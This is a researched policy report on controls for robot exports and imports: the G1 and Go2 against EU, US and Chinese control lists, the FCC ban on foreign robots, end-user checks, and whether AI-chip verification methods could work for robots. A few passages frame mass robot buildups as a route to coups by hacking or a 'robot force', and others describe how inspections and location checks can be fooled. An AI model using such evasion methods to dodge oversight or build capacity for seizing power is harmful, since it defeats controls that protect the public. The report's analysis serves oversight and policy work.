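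### One humanoid and one robot dog

Suppose a dealer in Germany has Unitree's basic G1 humanoid and Go2 robot dog in stock and wants to sell ten of each outside the EU. The table below gives the probable result for each entry, with the American robot entry added for comparison.

| Entry | What it covers | G1 humanoid | Go2 robot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B007 and 2B207 | Robots for explosives, intense radiation or extreme altitude | Outside | Outside; without an arm it may not be a "robot" |
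| Munitions list | Vehicles and robots designed or modified for military use | Outside, unless someone modifies it | Outside, unless someone modifies it |
| 6A003 | Thermal cameras, with many slow ones exempt | Outside; its depth camera is not thermal | Outside, unless the dealer adds a thermal camera |
| 6A008 | Very precise or specialised lidar | Outside | Outside |
| 7A002 and 7A003 | Precise gyroscopes and navigation systems | Almost certainly outside | Almost certainly outside |
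| 2B997 (United States only) | Robots that change their programs from sensor data | Probably inside, with licences for few destinations | Unclear, because it may not be a "robot" |

A dealer exporting robot dogs from Germany needs no licence to sell them to a power company in Chile. If the customer is the army of an embargoed country, and the dealer knows the army will fit the dogs with guns, the dealer must tell the German authority before shipping. If the army says it wants the dogs for patrol, the dealer may conclude that the catch-all control doesn't apply.

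The number of robots in an order hardly affects whether the rules cover them. An order for 10,000 G1s would be checked against the same entries as an order for ten, because the thresholds describe a single machine. A careful dealer might find so large an order suspicious and ask the authority about it, but nothing in the list would require the dealer to ask. Seeing a buildup in licence records would take a rule based on quantity, which the shared lists don't have.

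### America's ban on new foreign robots

The United States also restricts robots coming in, but there the aim is to keep dangerous or unwanted goods out of the country.

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates equipment that emits radio waves, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't receive it. National security agencies determine what poses such a risk, and the law requires the FCC to list it (FCC, 2026).

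The agencies' reasons were supply dependence and hacking. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes their warning that hostile actors could use the robots' data to watch Americans, or "remotely commandeer the robots". Commandeering the robots resembles the hacking route in Forethought's coup scenarios. Export controls do nothing to prevent it, but the import ban could help.

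The ban's definition is far broader than 2B007. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, it covers a mobile machine that:

- moves on the ground
- works at a distance from its operator, on command or from sensor data
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation

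The G1, the Go2 and many robot vacuum cleaners easily meet the import ban's definition of a robot. The definition does not cover cars, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices or fixed robot arms. An ordinary factory arm is therefore a "robot" under export law but not under the import ban, while a robot dog may be one under the ban but not under export law.

The FCC's term "foreign-produced" covers robots from any foreign country, not only China. Under the test, which comes from American government purchasing rules, a robot is domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65 per cent of the cost of all its parts, rising to 75 per cent in 2029. Cleary Trade Watch points out that robots from allied countries fail this test, and that robots assembled in America from foreign parts may fail it too.

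That second possibility is serious for humanoids. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up at least 40 per cent of a typical humanoid's parts cost, so an American company that imports all of them can't reach a domestic share above 60 per cent, even if every other part is American. It would have to find domestic actuators, design a robot in which actuators are a smaller share of the cost, or ask for an exemption.

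The entry covers only whole robots, whereas the December 2025 entry for drones also covers their critical components. An American builder may therefore still import any number of foreign joints. Someone building a robot force in the United States could use those parts freely, because the ban applies to equipment that needs a new authorisation for import, marketing or sale.

### What the ban leaves alone

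The ban stops only new models, so importers may still sell any robot that the FCC authorised before the listing, and owners may keep the robots they have. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) describes a waiver that allows software updates to existing models until at least 1 January 2029. The ban does not stop federal agencies from buying foreign robots, though other purchasing rules may.

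A maker can also apply to the Department of War for a conditional approval, which exempts a particular robot or class of robots. The application must arrive by 1 January 2028. It must identify owners with a stake of 5 per cent or more, directors' nationalities, any foreign government support and any sole-source suppliers, and include a detailed parts list with countries of origin. The maker must also submit a dated plan for moving production to the United States.

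These documents would be unusually informative for anyone tracking robot production because, unlike export licence applications, they would describe a robot's whole supply chain, including suppliers that companies leave out of their annual reports. But the information goes to the American government, and only from companies that want to sell new foreign-produced models in the United States, so a company that builds robots only for its own use has no reason to apply.

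The FCC granted the first approvals to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna on 9 September 2026, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). In October the FCC gave the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reports that the waiver was meant to avoid disrupting chip manufacturing for Intel's customers. This is probably the waiver that *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes as the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot.

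Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) counts four additions to the Covered List in eight months that each cover a whole category of foreign-made equipment, first drones and routers, then robots and power inverters. Before that, the list mainly covered named companies, such as Huawei. The government can ban a whole category without evidence about any particular maker, but the ban treats a Swedish lawn mower and a Chinese humanoid the same until someone reviews an application.

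### Bills in Congress

Two proposals in Congress share the name GUARD Act. The first is H.R. 9129, a bill that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, announced with Jay Obernolte on 3 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) reports that the bill would direct security agencies to review humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary countries and would put certain ones on the Covered List. Moolenaar argues that Chinese robots contain back doors for espionage and that their makers use the revenue to develop armed robots.

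A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill in late July. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reports that Michael Robbins, who heads the trade association for uncrewed vehicles, told the subcommittee that China was repeating the strategy it had used to dominate the drone market. The association's members include companies that would gain from less Chinese competition. Days later, the FCC's listing did much of what the bill proposes and covered robots from every foreign country.

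The other GUARD Act is section 163 of the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800, and would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. It does not cover robot dogs or private buyers. The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026. Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, treats the vote as part of a wider campaign against Chinese technology. The section will become law only if it stays in the bill after negotiation with the Senate. Cleary Trade Watch expects it to have little practical effect because the Pentagon already faces limits on what it can buy.

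The American Security Robotics Act would extend a purchasing ban of this kind to federal agencies in general. These bills would govern which robots the American government and American customers may buy, but none would require anyone to report how many robots a company builds or who receives them.

### Objections at home and the response from China

American robotics researchers have reason to worry about the ban, because many laboratories rely on cheap Chinese machines and can't easily build their own from American parts, given the gaps in domestic supply that Bethel and colleagues found. A laboratory can keep its robots and buy more of the same model, but it can't buy a new model unless the maker gets an exemption.

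*One (1) Unitree Robotics Go2 EDU* (2024), a government purchasing notice, records a waiver of the usual preference for American goods that let the US Army buy a single Unitree robot dog. The Army's stated reason was that American offers were insufficient to meet its requirement. American companies make robot dogs, and one purchase proves little about the whole market, but the notice is evidence that domestic supply was limited two years before the ban.

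The ban may eventually help by creating demand for American joints and motors, but only if companies invest before their stock of authorised foreign models becomes obsolete and the rules stay the same long enough to justify building a factory. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) warned in August that the listing was not the final action on the subject.

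Chinese robot makers began by working out how much of their business was at risk. Chen (2026), in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, reports concern that their future products might not reach the American market. China has responded reciprocally to American export controls. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports that when Washington extended the suspension of the affiliates rule in November, China extended its own pause on several measures, including export controls on 16 American entities, by two months. Both pauses could end in January 2027.

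From December 2026, China requires export licences for advanced legged robots. The American and European lists have no equivalent entry.

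## What do China's licence rules for robots and their parts cover?

On 30 November 2026, China's commerce ministry and customs administration issued Announcement No. 63 (2026), which adds legged robots to the country's dual-use control list from 29 December. Chinese exporters will then need a licence for any robot dog that meets one of seven performance thresholds, for strong joints made for such robots, and for four kinds of software and ten kinds of know-how. Most humanoids are outside the rules for machines and joints, but the rules do cover software and know-how made for humanoids.

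### The thresholds for whole robots

The announcement sets separate thresholds for robots that walk and for wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs. A robot requires a licence if it meets any one row of this table.

| Property | Legged robots | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more with battery, at rated load; or 65 kg or more without battery | Same |
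| Temperature at which it works stably | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Able to use a radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Maximum speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Maximum jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Maximum climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Two of the thresholds are unclear. One is the 80 kg limit, which several English reports describe as the robot's weight with its battery, leaving out the words "at rated load". A 60 kg robot that can carry 40 kg is over the limit if the load counts and under it if not.

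The announcement also doesn't define "radio set". The ministry presumably means dedicated long-range radios of the kind soldiers and rescue teams carry. Almost every modern robot has Wi-Fi, which is a radio link, so counting it would cover nearly all robot dogs and make the other six thresholds pointless.

### Why most humanoids are exempt

The announcement defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs, which includes humanoids. A note exempts one-legged and two-legged robots from the thresholds unless they can be joined into a controlled machine. Without that condition, a company could ship a robot dog as a pair of two-legged halves for the buyer to connect.

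The note exempts two-legged robots whatever their weight, so a 100 kg humanoid that ran at 25 km/h would still be exempt. Many English reports leave this out. Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story that lists humanoids among the restricted robots. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) suggests that small consumer humanoids are exempt because they weigh too little.

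Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) reports that finished humanoids appear to be broadly exempt, and attributes this to their limited military potential. That reason doesn't cover domestic repression, for which less capable robots may be enough. If a foreign police force ordered 10,000 Chinese humanoids, nothing in the announcement would require a licence for the machines.

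Article 12 of China's Export Control Law is a catch-all control that could apply. It requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the goods may endanger China's national security or interests, or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. These grounds do not include repression by a friendly foreign government.

### Four robots against the thresholds

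The B2 is Unitree's large robot dog for industrial work. According to Unitree, it has a top speed of more than 6 metres a second (21.6 km/h), a range of more than 20 km without a load, a jump of more than 1.6 metres, a climbing height of 40 cm and an upper operating temperature of 55°C. It therefore meets five of the seven thresholds. It weighs about 60 kg with its battery and can walk while carrying more than 40 kg, so it also meets the weight threshold if the load counts.

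But published specifications for the same robot can differ. Weston Robot's *B2 Robot Dog* (2024), a dealer's user guide, gives a speed of 3.5 metres a second (12.6 km/h), limited for safety, and a maximum step of less than 25 cm. By those figures the B2 falls below the speed and climbing thresholds, though it still needs a licence because of its jump and operating temperature. The announcement is unclear on whether a software speed limit counts as lowering a robot's maximum speed. If it does, an exporter could ship a speed-limited robot and the buyer could then remove the limit.

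The climbing threshold covers ordinary inspection robots as well as exceptional ones. China's rules don't apply to Spot, an American robot dog, but a Chinese copy would need a licence because of its step height alone. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* (2023) lists a maximum step height of 30 cm and a speed of 1.6 metres a second (5.8 km/h), which is less than a third of the threshold speed.

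Unitree's small Go2 is a closer case. iFixit's *Unitree Go2* gives a weight of 15 kg, a maximum load of 10 kg and a top speed of 5 metres a second (18 km/h), all below the limits. Its battery lasts one to two hours and it walks at up to 2.5 metres a second, so in theory it could cover 18 km on one charge. It probably can't keep up that speed for two hours, though. Jumping could also matter, since the 60 cm threshold is less than the robot's length. Chinese commentators expect most small robot dogs to stay outside the rules, but an exporter would need measurements to be sure.

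The G1 humanoid needs no licence, because it has two legs.

The companies most affected are therefore those that sell large robot dogs to industry. Huxiu's *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (2026) cites estimates by Counterpoint Research that makers shipped nearly 35,000 four-legged robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, about 40 per cent of them for industrial use. Chinese companies made more than 90 per cent of the total. If their share of the industrial ones was similar, they shipped roughly 12,600 of those (35,000 × 0.4 × 0.9). Any that stayed in China would not have needed a licence.

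Unitree ranks fourth in the industrial market. Yicai's *机器人出口管制将实施* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects industrial robot dogs to bring in about 10 per cent of Unitree's 2026 revenue. DEEP Robotics, a Hangzhou company that makes robot dogs for power stations and fire services, is more exposed to the licence rules. In 2025 it earned more than half its revenue from its X series, selling 681 robots at an average of 287,500 yuan (about $41,000). Its overseas revenue grew by about 500 per cent that year, though from a small base.

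### Joints, software and know-how

The rule on joints covers a complete actuator module only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its maximum torque is more than 200 N·m
- its maximum torque is more than 100 N·m for each kilogram of its weight
- its maker specially designed it for a robot that is itself controlled

A report by STAR Market Daily (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper, also gets this wrong. It presents the two torque figures as alternatives, which would make the rule much broader. The joints in Unitree's B2 have a torque of about 360 N·m, so they meet the second condition only if each weighs less than 3.6 kg.

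The third condition matters most for humanoids. A joint designed for Tesla's Optimus should be exempt however strong it is, because Optimus has two legs and so isn't a controlled robot. As written, the rule doesn't cover joints for humanoids, which are American companies' main purchase. Modern Robotics & A.I. nevertheless relays a view from the technology site Ars Technica that the joint rule is the biggest warning sign for those companies. The rule also doesn't cover motors, strain-wave gears, roller screws or sensors sold separately. A supplier that sells one model of joint for both robot dogs and humanoids will have to decide which kind of robot the joint was designed for.

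The rules on software and know-how have no performance thresholds, and they apply to items specially designed for "all types of legged robots". Stan and Yicai both take this to include humanoids. The four categories of software are:

- robot operating systems
- simulation systems
- platforms that connect robots with local computers and the cloud
- systems for collecting data and training models

The ten categories of know-how are:

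- the design of robot arms
- dexterous hands
- intelligent flexible joints
- sensors of several kinds working together
- the merging of data from those sensors
- control of movement and tasks, except for basic research
- decisions about tasks
- interaction between people and robots
- positioning and navigation
- groups of robots working together

Every humanoid ships with an operating system and control software, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether that software needs its own licence. If it does, the exemption for humanoid hardware would have little practical effect. UBTech, a large Chinese humanoid maker, said on 1 December that it understood the controls to have no direct effect on its business, which suggests it expects to ship robots with their software as before. Huxiu advises companies to assess the machine and the software separately.

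Companies can also easily export know-how without sending anything through customs. Under China's 2024 regulation on dual-use items, as translated by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security, a Chinese citizen or company exports a controlled item by providing it to a foreign person or organisation, and technical data count as items. A Chinese engineer who explains the design of a robot hand to a foreign partner in Shanghai may therefore need a licence. Tesla's Chinese suppliers that plan to build joints in Thailand may also need one if they transfer joint designs to a foreign subsidiary.

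These rules may matter more than the thresholds for machines to someone trying to build a large robot force outside China. They could buy Chinese humanoids without a licence, but would need one for specially designed Chinese know-how on making the robots work as a group.

### What exporters have to declare

Exporters of controlled items must write on the customs declaration that the goods are dual-use and give their control code. Exporters of goods that fall just short of being controlled must write that the goods are not controlled and state their actual specifications. If customs officers doubt a declaration, they can question it and hold the goods until they have an answer.

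Chinese customs will therefore receive the specifications of many robots that need no licence. If a company ships 500 robot dogs with a top speed of 19 km/h to a distributor in the Gulf, the declaration will now show the speed as well as the quantity, value and destination. An official could compare it with earlier declarations and notice that several distributors were ordering the same machine, or that a maker had redesigned a robot to stay just below a limit.

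Customs has also made declarations easier to search. In April 2026 it added two fields for goods under export restrictions, one for an identification code and one for the details the restriction requires. According to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce bureau (April 2026), the system prompts the exporter when the goods' customs code matches a restriction. Exporters could previously put these details in a free-text box, which is harder to analyse.

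Customs declarations give an incomplete record of these exports. The announcement doesn't define how close to a threshold an item must be to require declaration, so a cautious exporter will declare more than a careless one. It is also unclear whether a fast humanoid counts as near the thresholds or is exempt. Software sent over the internet needs no customs declaration. The declared information belongs to the Chinese government, which has no duty to share it with foreign governments worried about a buyer.

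Licence applications will contain more detail because they identify the end user and end use. Huxiu expects this to be hardest on young companies that rely on foreign distributors, because they may not know who ends up with their robots. Draft licence rules from September 2025, described in a notice by CISTEC (2025), would treat a shipment that doesn't match the licensed end user or end use as an unlicensed export. The ministry normally has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on an application.

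### Drones and magnets came first

Since September 2023, China has required export licences for some complete drones and for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radio equipment and anti-drone systems. It revised the thresholds in 2024, and in December of that year it replaced its older control lists and more than ten separate announcements with a single list, to which robots will be added.

In August 2026, China tightened a control without rewriting it. On 5 August, eight days after the United States barred new models of foreign robots, the ministry announced that it would strictly review each export of listed drones, drone parts and related know-how to the United States, with none of the usual simplified procedures. The text, reproduced in the Shenzhen bulletin for August 2026, sets no new thresholds. Also on 5 August, China banned dealings with an American testing laboratory that it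 accused of helping the FCC.

Items on the list are also subject to restrictions on particular countries. Han Kun's *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026), a review by a Chinese law firm, describes a January 2026 announcement that bans the export of any dual-use item to Japan's military, or to any user who would help to strengthen that military. From 29 December, the ban will therefore cover robot dogs such as the B2. China imposed a similar ban on sales to the American military in December 2024.

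In April 2025 China began to require licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and this directly affected a humanoid maker. Neodymium, the main rare earth in robot motors, was not one of the seven. But magnet makers often add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, which do need a licence, so that the magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot.

Elon Musk discussed Optimus and the magnet shortage on Tesla's earnings call that month. He said China wanted assurances that the magnets would not have a military use, and that Tesla was working with Beijing to get a licence. He said the magnets were just going into a humanoid robot. His remarks are the only public account of the request, and he didn't say what form the assurances would take.

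The episode is close to what an early-warning system would need, because a government asked the builder of a humanoid what its robots were for before the builder had made many of them. The application would also have had to state a quantity, from which anyone who knows how many magnets a robot needs could estimate the number of robots. A licence application also identifies the buyer, which trade statistics on magnets do not. But an assurance about magnets is hard to check once the magnets are sealed inside motors in a factory abroad.

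China announced much wider rare-earth rules in October 2025, which would have applied to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended them for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, and the White House said China would also issue American users general licences, which cover repeated shipments. The suspension did not remove the April 2025 licence requirement. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026 unless Beijing extended it, as it did with several other trade measures until January 2027.

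### Why Beijing may want these licences

The official reason for the controls is security. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), a ministry spokesperson says the items can be used for military reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that China will approve applications that meet the requirements. The ministry also informed some foreign governments before the announcement. In China National Radio's *部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制？* (2026), Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, says robot dogs cross grass, sand, rubble and snow better than wheeled or tracked machines and can carry guns or explosives. He adds that cheap ones could attack in large groups.

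The thresholds support this explanation, because range, radio links and tolerance of extreme temperatures matter much more to an army than to a university laboratory. But the announcement leaves out wheeled and tracked robots, which do most of the work done by robots in Ukraine. It also controls know-how about hands and human interaction, even for robots whose hardware the ministry considers safe to export.

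The aim of keeping know-how in China explains those categories better. Gao connects the timing to China's lead in four-legged robots and its ability to mass-produce them. Other recent measures have the same aim. The Shenzhen bulletin reports that since September 2026 the government has been able to stop Chinese citizens who break export control or technology rules from leaving the country, if they may endanger industrial or technological security. The rule sets no time limit. National Business Daily lists an October 2026 ministry statement on new controls for tunnel-boring machines, which China also makes on a large scale.

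Some observers see the controls as a bargaining tool. China introduced them four months after the American ban on new foreign robots and about a month after Trump declared imports of foreign factory robots a threat to national security. Han Kun's *准入式贸易管控* (2026) calls China's August measures reciprocal, and according to Ars Technica, as relayed by Modern Robotics & A.I., the robot rules may be a response too. A licence requirement lets officials delay or refuse a sale without announcing a new policy.

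However, the rules put little pressure on American robot builders. They apply to every destination, and they omit humanoid joints, the parts for which American builders depend most on China. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. A government that wanted to hurt Tesla would have restricted joints first, and China could still do so by deleting the condition that a joint must be made for a controlled robot. The ministry also wants Chinese robots to sell abroad. An export guide for robot makers (March 2026) on its website highlights exports of $1.74 billion in 2025, up 52 per cent in a year.

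Security is the most convincing explanation for the rules on robot dogs, and protecting China's lead is the most convincing for those on software and know-how. Bargaining power is probably a welcome side effect. Licence decisions after 29 December will be better evidence of China's motives than the announcement. If the ministry approves a B2 for a German power company but refuses the same robot to an American one, the case for a bargaining motive will be much stronger.

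## How is a buyer's stated use checked?

Governments that license robot exports, including China's from 29 December, have to judge foreign buyers mostly from documents, and most buyers never receive a visit.

### One order, from certificate to inspection

Take the earlier example of 200 robot dogs that a foreign distributor orders for inspecting power stations, and suppose that each has a thermal camera good enough to need a licence. The manufacturer should get an end-user certificate from the power company, because the distributor will hold the robots only briefly. Besides the end user, the end use and the promise not to resell, a certificate typically contains:

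- the names and addresses of the manufacturer and the distributor
- the model, quantity and value of the goods, and the contract number
- sometimes, the site where the buyer will use the goods
- in some cases, a promise to confirm delivery
- the date, a signature, and the signer's name and position

For the most sensitive American weapons, the buyer signs a standard State Department form, and the department can require the buyer's government to sign too. An ordinary company often signs a statement on its letterhead, without a government signature.

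Officials must then confirm that the certificate is genuine. They may compare the signature and stamp with samples on file, or ask their embassy to telephone the signer. The embassy has to look up the number independently, because a forger can put a false one on the letterhead. These checks don't detect false statements signed by real officials, and arms traffickers have often paid officials to sign them.

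The next step is the pre-licence check. For American arms sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), the State Department asks its own regional experts whether a sale fits American policy and refers it to the Pentagon for a technical review. The department may also verify the buyer. It then approves the application, approves it with conditions, returns it for correction or refuses it.

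Conditions can restrict where the buyer keeps the goods or who may repair them. An American arms licence also expires after four years, or once the exporter has delivered the approved quantity or value. If the power company had bought its robots under a licence like this and later wanted 2,000 more, the manufacturer would have to apply again, and officials could ask why.

When the robots arrive, the buyer or the local customs authority confirms delivery in writing. Months later an inspector may visit and compare the serial numbers on the robots with those on the export papers. This is harder for robots than for machine tools bolted to a floor, because a robot dog may be working at another power station that day. The inspector must then travel there or rely on the company's log.

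If a buyer breaks its promises, the exporting government can prosecute only people it can bring to court. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 65 criminal convictions, 455 warning letters and 232 seizures in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, though some of the convictions were for offences such as drug trafficking. A foreign buyer mainly risks losing future supplies, for example by being placed on the Entity List, to which the Bureau added 142 names in 2025.

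### How many buyers receive a visit

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks the foreign buyers of arms that American companies sell directly. In fiscal 2025 it began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's figures by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 per cent unfavourable. The share was more than a third the previous year, according to the firm's earlier summary, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

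Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick out orders for checking, so the unfavourable rate for all arms exports is probably much lower than 27 per cent. An unfavourable result does not prove diversion. The most common cause was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the buyer existed. The regional rates are based on few cases. South and Central Asia had the highest unfavourable rate, at 50 per cent, but only about 16 of the year's new checks were there.

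Blue Lantern is small compared with the trade it monitors. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that the State Department received nearly 3,000 licence applications for South Korea alone over three years, or about 1,000 a year for one country, compared with some 390 checks worldwide. The department approved about 82 per cent of the Korean applications and refused three. It returned almost all the rest because they were incomplete or needed more information.

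The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use goods, runs the American end-use checks most likely to cover a robot. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and its own officers at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of them. Only 54 took place before shipment, though these are the most valuable for early warning because the buyer does not yet have the goods. The Bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-shipment check.

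The other 1,786 were visits after delivery, equal to about 6 per cent of the year's applications. The share of licensed exports that the Bureau inspects is probably lower, since it can also visit buyers of goods that needed no licence. Its annual report does not say what share of results were unfavourable, so outsiders cannot tell how often the Bureau finds a problem.

Congress roughly doubled the Bureau's funding between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and the number of funded posts rose from 403 to 585, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO also told the Bureau to plan its workforce further ahead and to consult the other agencies that review licences before changing licence conditions.

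The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the American government itself supplies. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program*, the receiving government agrees, before delivery, to use the arms only for their intended purpose, to keep them secure, not to pass them on without written consent, and to let American officials observe their use.

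GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes routine and enhanced checks. Embassy staff must make a routine check at least once a quarter, looking at American equipment in the course of other duties. One officer noticed markings on vehicles that suggested an unauthorised unit had them. Staff make an enhanced check of sensitive items every year, counting them by serial number and assessing how securely they are stored. In one such count, they found that some night-vision devices were missing.

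By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations, but the State Department had reported only three to Congress since 2019. The department could not show that it had decided whether most of the others met the legal test for reporting. A finding of substantial violation can end future arms sales to a country, which may make officials reluctant to make one. At least 12 incidents became known through news reports or social media.

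War makes the checks harder. The Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the items in Israel that required enhanced checks in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the Gaza war, according to an inspector general's audit described in Noury's *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). The auditors blamed staff shortages and conditions in Israel. In Ukraine, early gaps in tracking shrank after the United States added staff and expanded enhanced checks (The Intercept, 2025), which suggests that more inspectors can help even during a war. The rules may change, because an executive order of February 2026 calls for a review of enhanced monitoring, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*.

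Switzerland began inspecting exported arms in 2012, after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria. Germany made its first inspection in 2017, in India. Both countries secure the right to inspect before they grant an export licence. They usually make fewer than ten visits a year, too few to calculate a meaningful failure rate. They concentrate on military equipment such as rifles, and neither programme would cover an ordinary robot dog.

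### Inspectors need the host's consent

Inspectors abroad have no power to enter a building without consent. A buyer that promised access in its certificate can still refuse, and the exporting government can then only stop supplying it. The host government can also block inspections of every buyer in the country, or allow them on terms that make them useless. American officials told GAO that some partner governments restricted access to weapons stores. Since 2022 the Pentagon has let governments in hostile environments count their American weapons themselves and report the results.

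American inspectors have the most difficulty checking end use in China. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges visits to Chinese companies and sends its own officials along, so a company can expect advance notice. China's export control law also forbids anyone in the country to give foreigners information about controlled exports if doing so could endanger national security.

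In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if the Chinese government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it could move the company to the Entity List. The threat worked because the companies wanted American goods. China's commerce ministry began to allow more visits, and in December the department took 25 Chinese names off the Unverified List.

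China has the leverage with robots because it makes most of them. Under its 2024 regulation on dual-use items, the commerce ministry can investigate foreign end users and put those that don't cooperate on a watch list. It could ask to see a large Unitree robot dog at a German power company, but it would need Germany's consent to send inspectors. If the buyer were the police force of a friendly government, the ministry might never ask to see the robot.

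Even a thorough visit could miss misuse in that case. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect it. American law also allows foreign governments to use American arms for internal security.

### Could methods for AI chips work on robots?

Officials have similar trouble tracking exported AI chips, and researchers have recently worked out cheaper ways to do it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods that they think governments could introduce within about a year. They group the methods by whether they check where the chips are, who has them, or what the owner does with them. Each method has to make evasion more expensive, but not impossible.

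The table gives their rating of each method for chips. The last column is a judgement about how well each method would suit robots.

| Method | Effectiveness for chips | Effectiveness for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample through shipping papers | Low | Low, since buyers can forge the same papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Fairly high if the robots return to a base |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Low, because robots leave the building |
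| Live video tour, directed by an auditor | Medium | Medium |
| Random requests to return an item | High | Fairly high for small robots |
| Location from signal delay | High | Low on mobile networks, better at a wired dock |
| Closer checks on customers and their owners | Medium | Medium |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Medium |
| Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Low to medium, because the quantity can be revealing |
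| Audits of computing power rented from cloud companies | Medium | Useful only for robots that depend on remote computers |

Physical inspection is less reliable than its high rating suggests. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the indictment, they set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers for inspectors to see, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the identity of everyone present and to confirm that the equipment works. A dummy robot would be easier to detect than a dummy server, because an inspector can ask to see it walk.

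Random return requests let officials check chips without travelling. The authority picks serial numbers at random, and the owner must send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A smuggled chip would probably arrive late or not at all. The method needs a central register of who owns each chip, and staff trained to recognise a swapped serial number.

Suppose the power company has secretly passed on 20 of the 200 robot dogs. If officials ask for 20 robots at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the missing ones is about 89 per cent. A 15-kilogram robot dog fits in the back of a car, but a 35-kilogram humanoid needs a van. Airlines restrict batteries as large as the humanoid's, so its owner would have to live within driving distance. The owner would also need a spare while the robot was away.

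Delay-based checks time a chip's reply to a server to work out how far away the chip could be. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version, and in March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

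The method has gaps even for chips. A buyer can slow the replies to hide a chip's location, use fast private lines to make the chip seem closer than it is, or take over one of the servers. The method also cannot find a chip that is still in a box.

Robots would be much harder to locate. A robot on a mobile phone network might take 40 milliseconds to reply, mostly because of delays in the network. By the same formula, it could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, farther than from Berlin to Baghdad. A wired charging dock would give a better estimate, but the owner can leave the dock unplugged. Losing contact with a robot is also less suspicious than losing contact with a data centre, because some robots, such as those that inspect tunnels, lose their connection every day.

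Location is also less informative for robots than for chips. A controlled chip in the wrong country is itself a violation, but a government can use robots against its own people while keeping them where the certificate says they should be.

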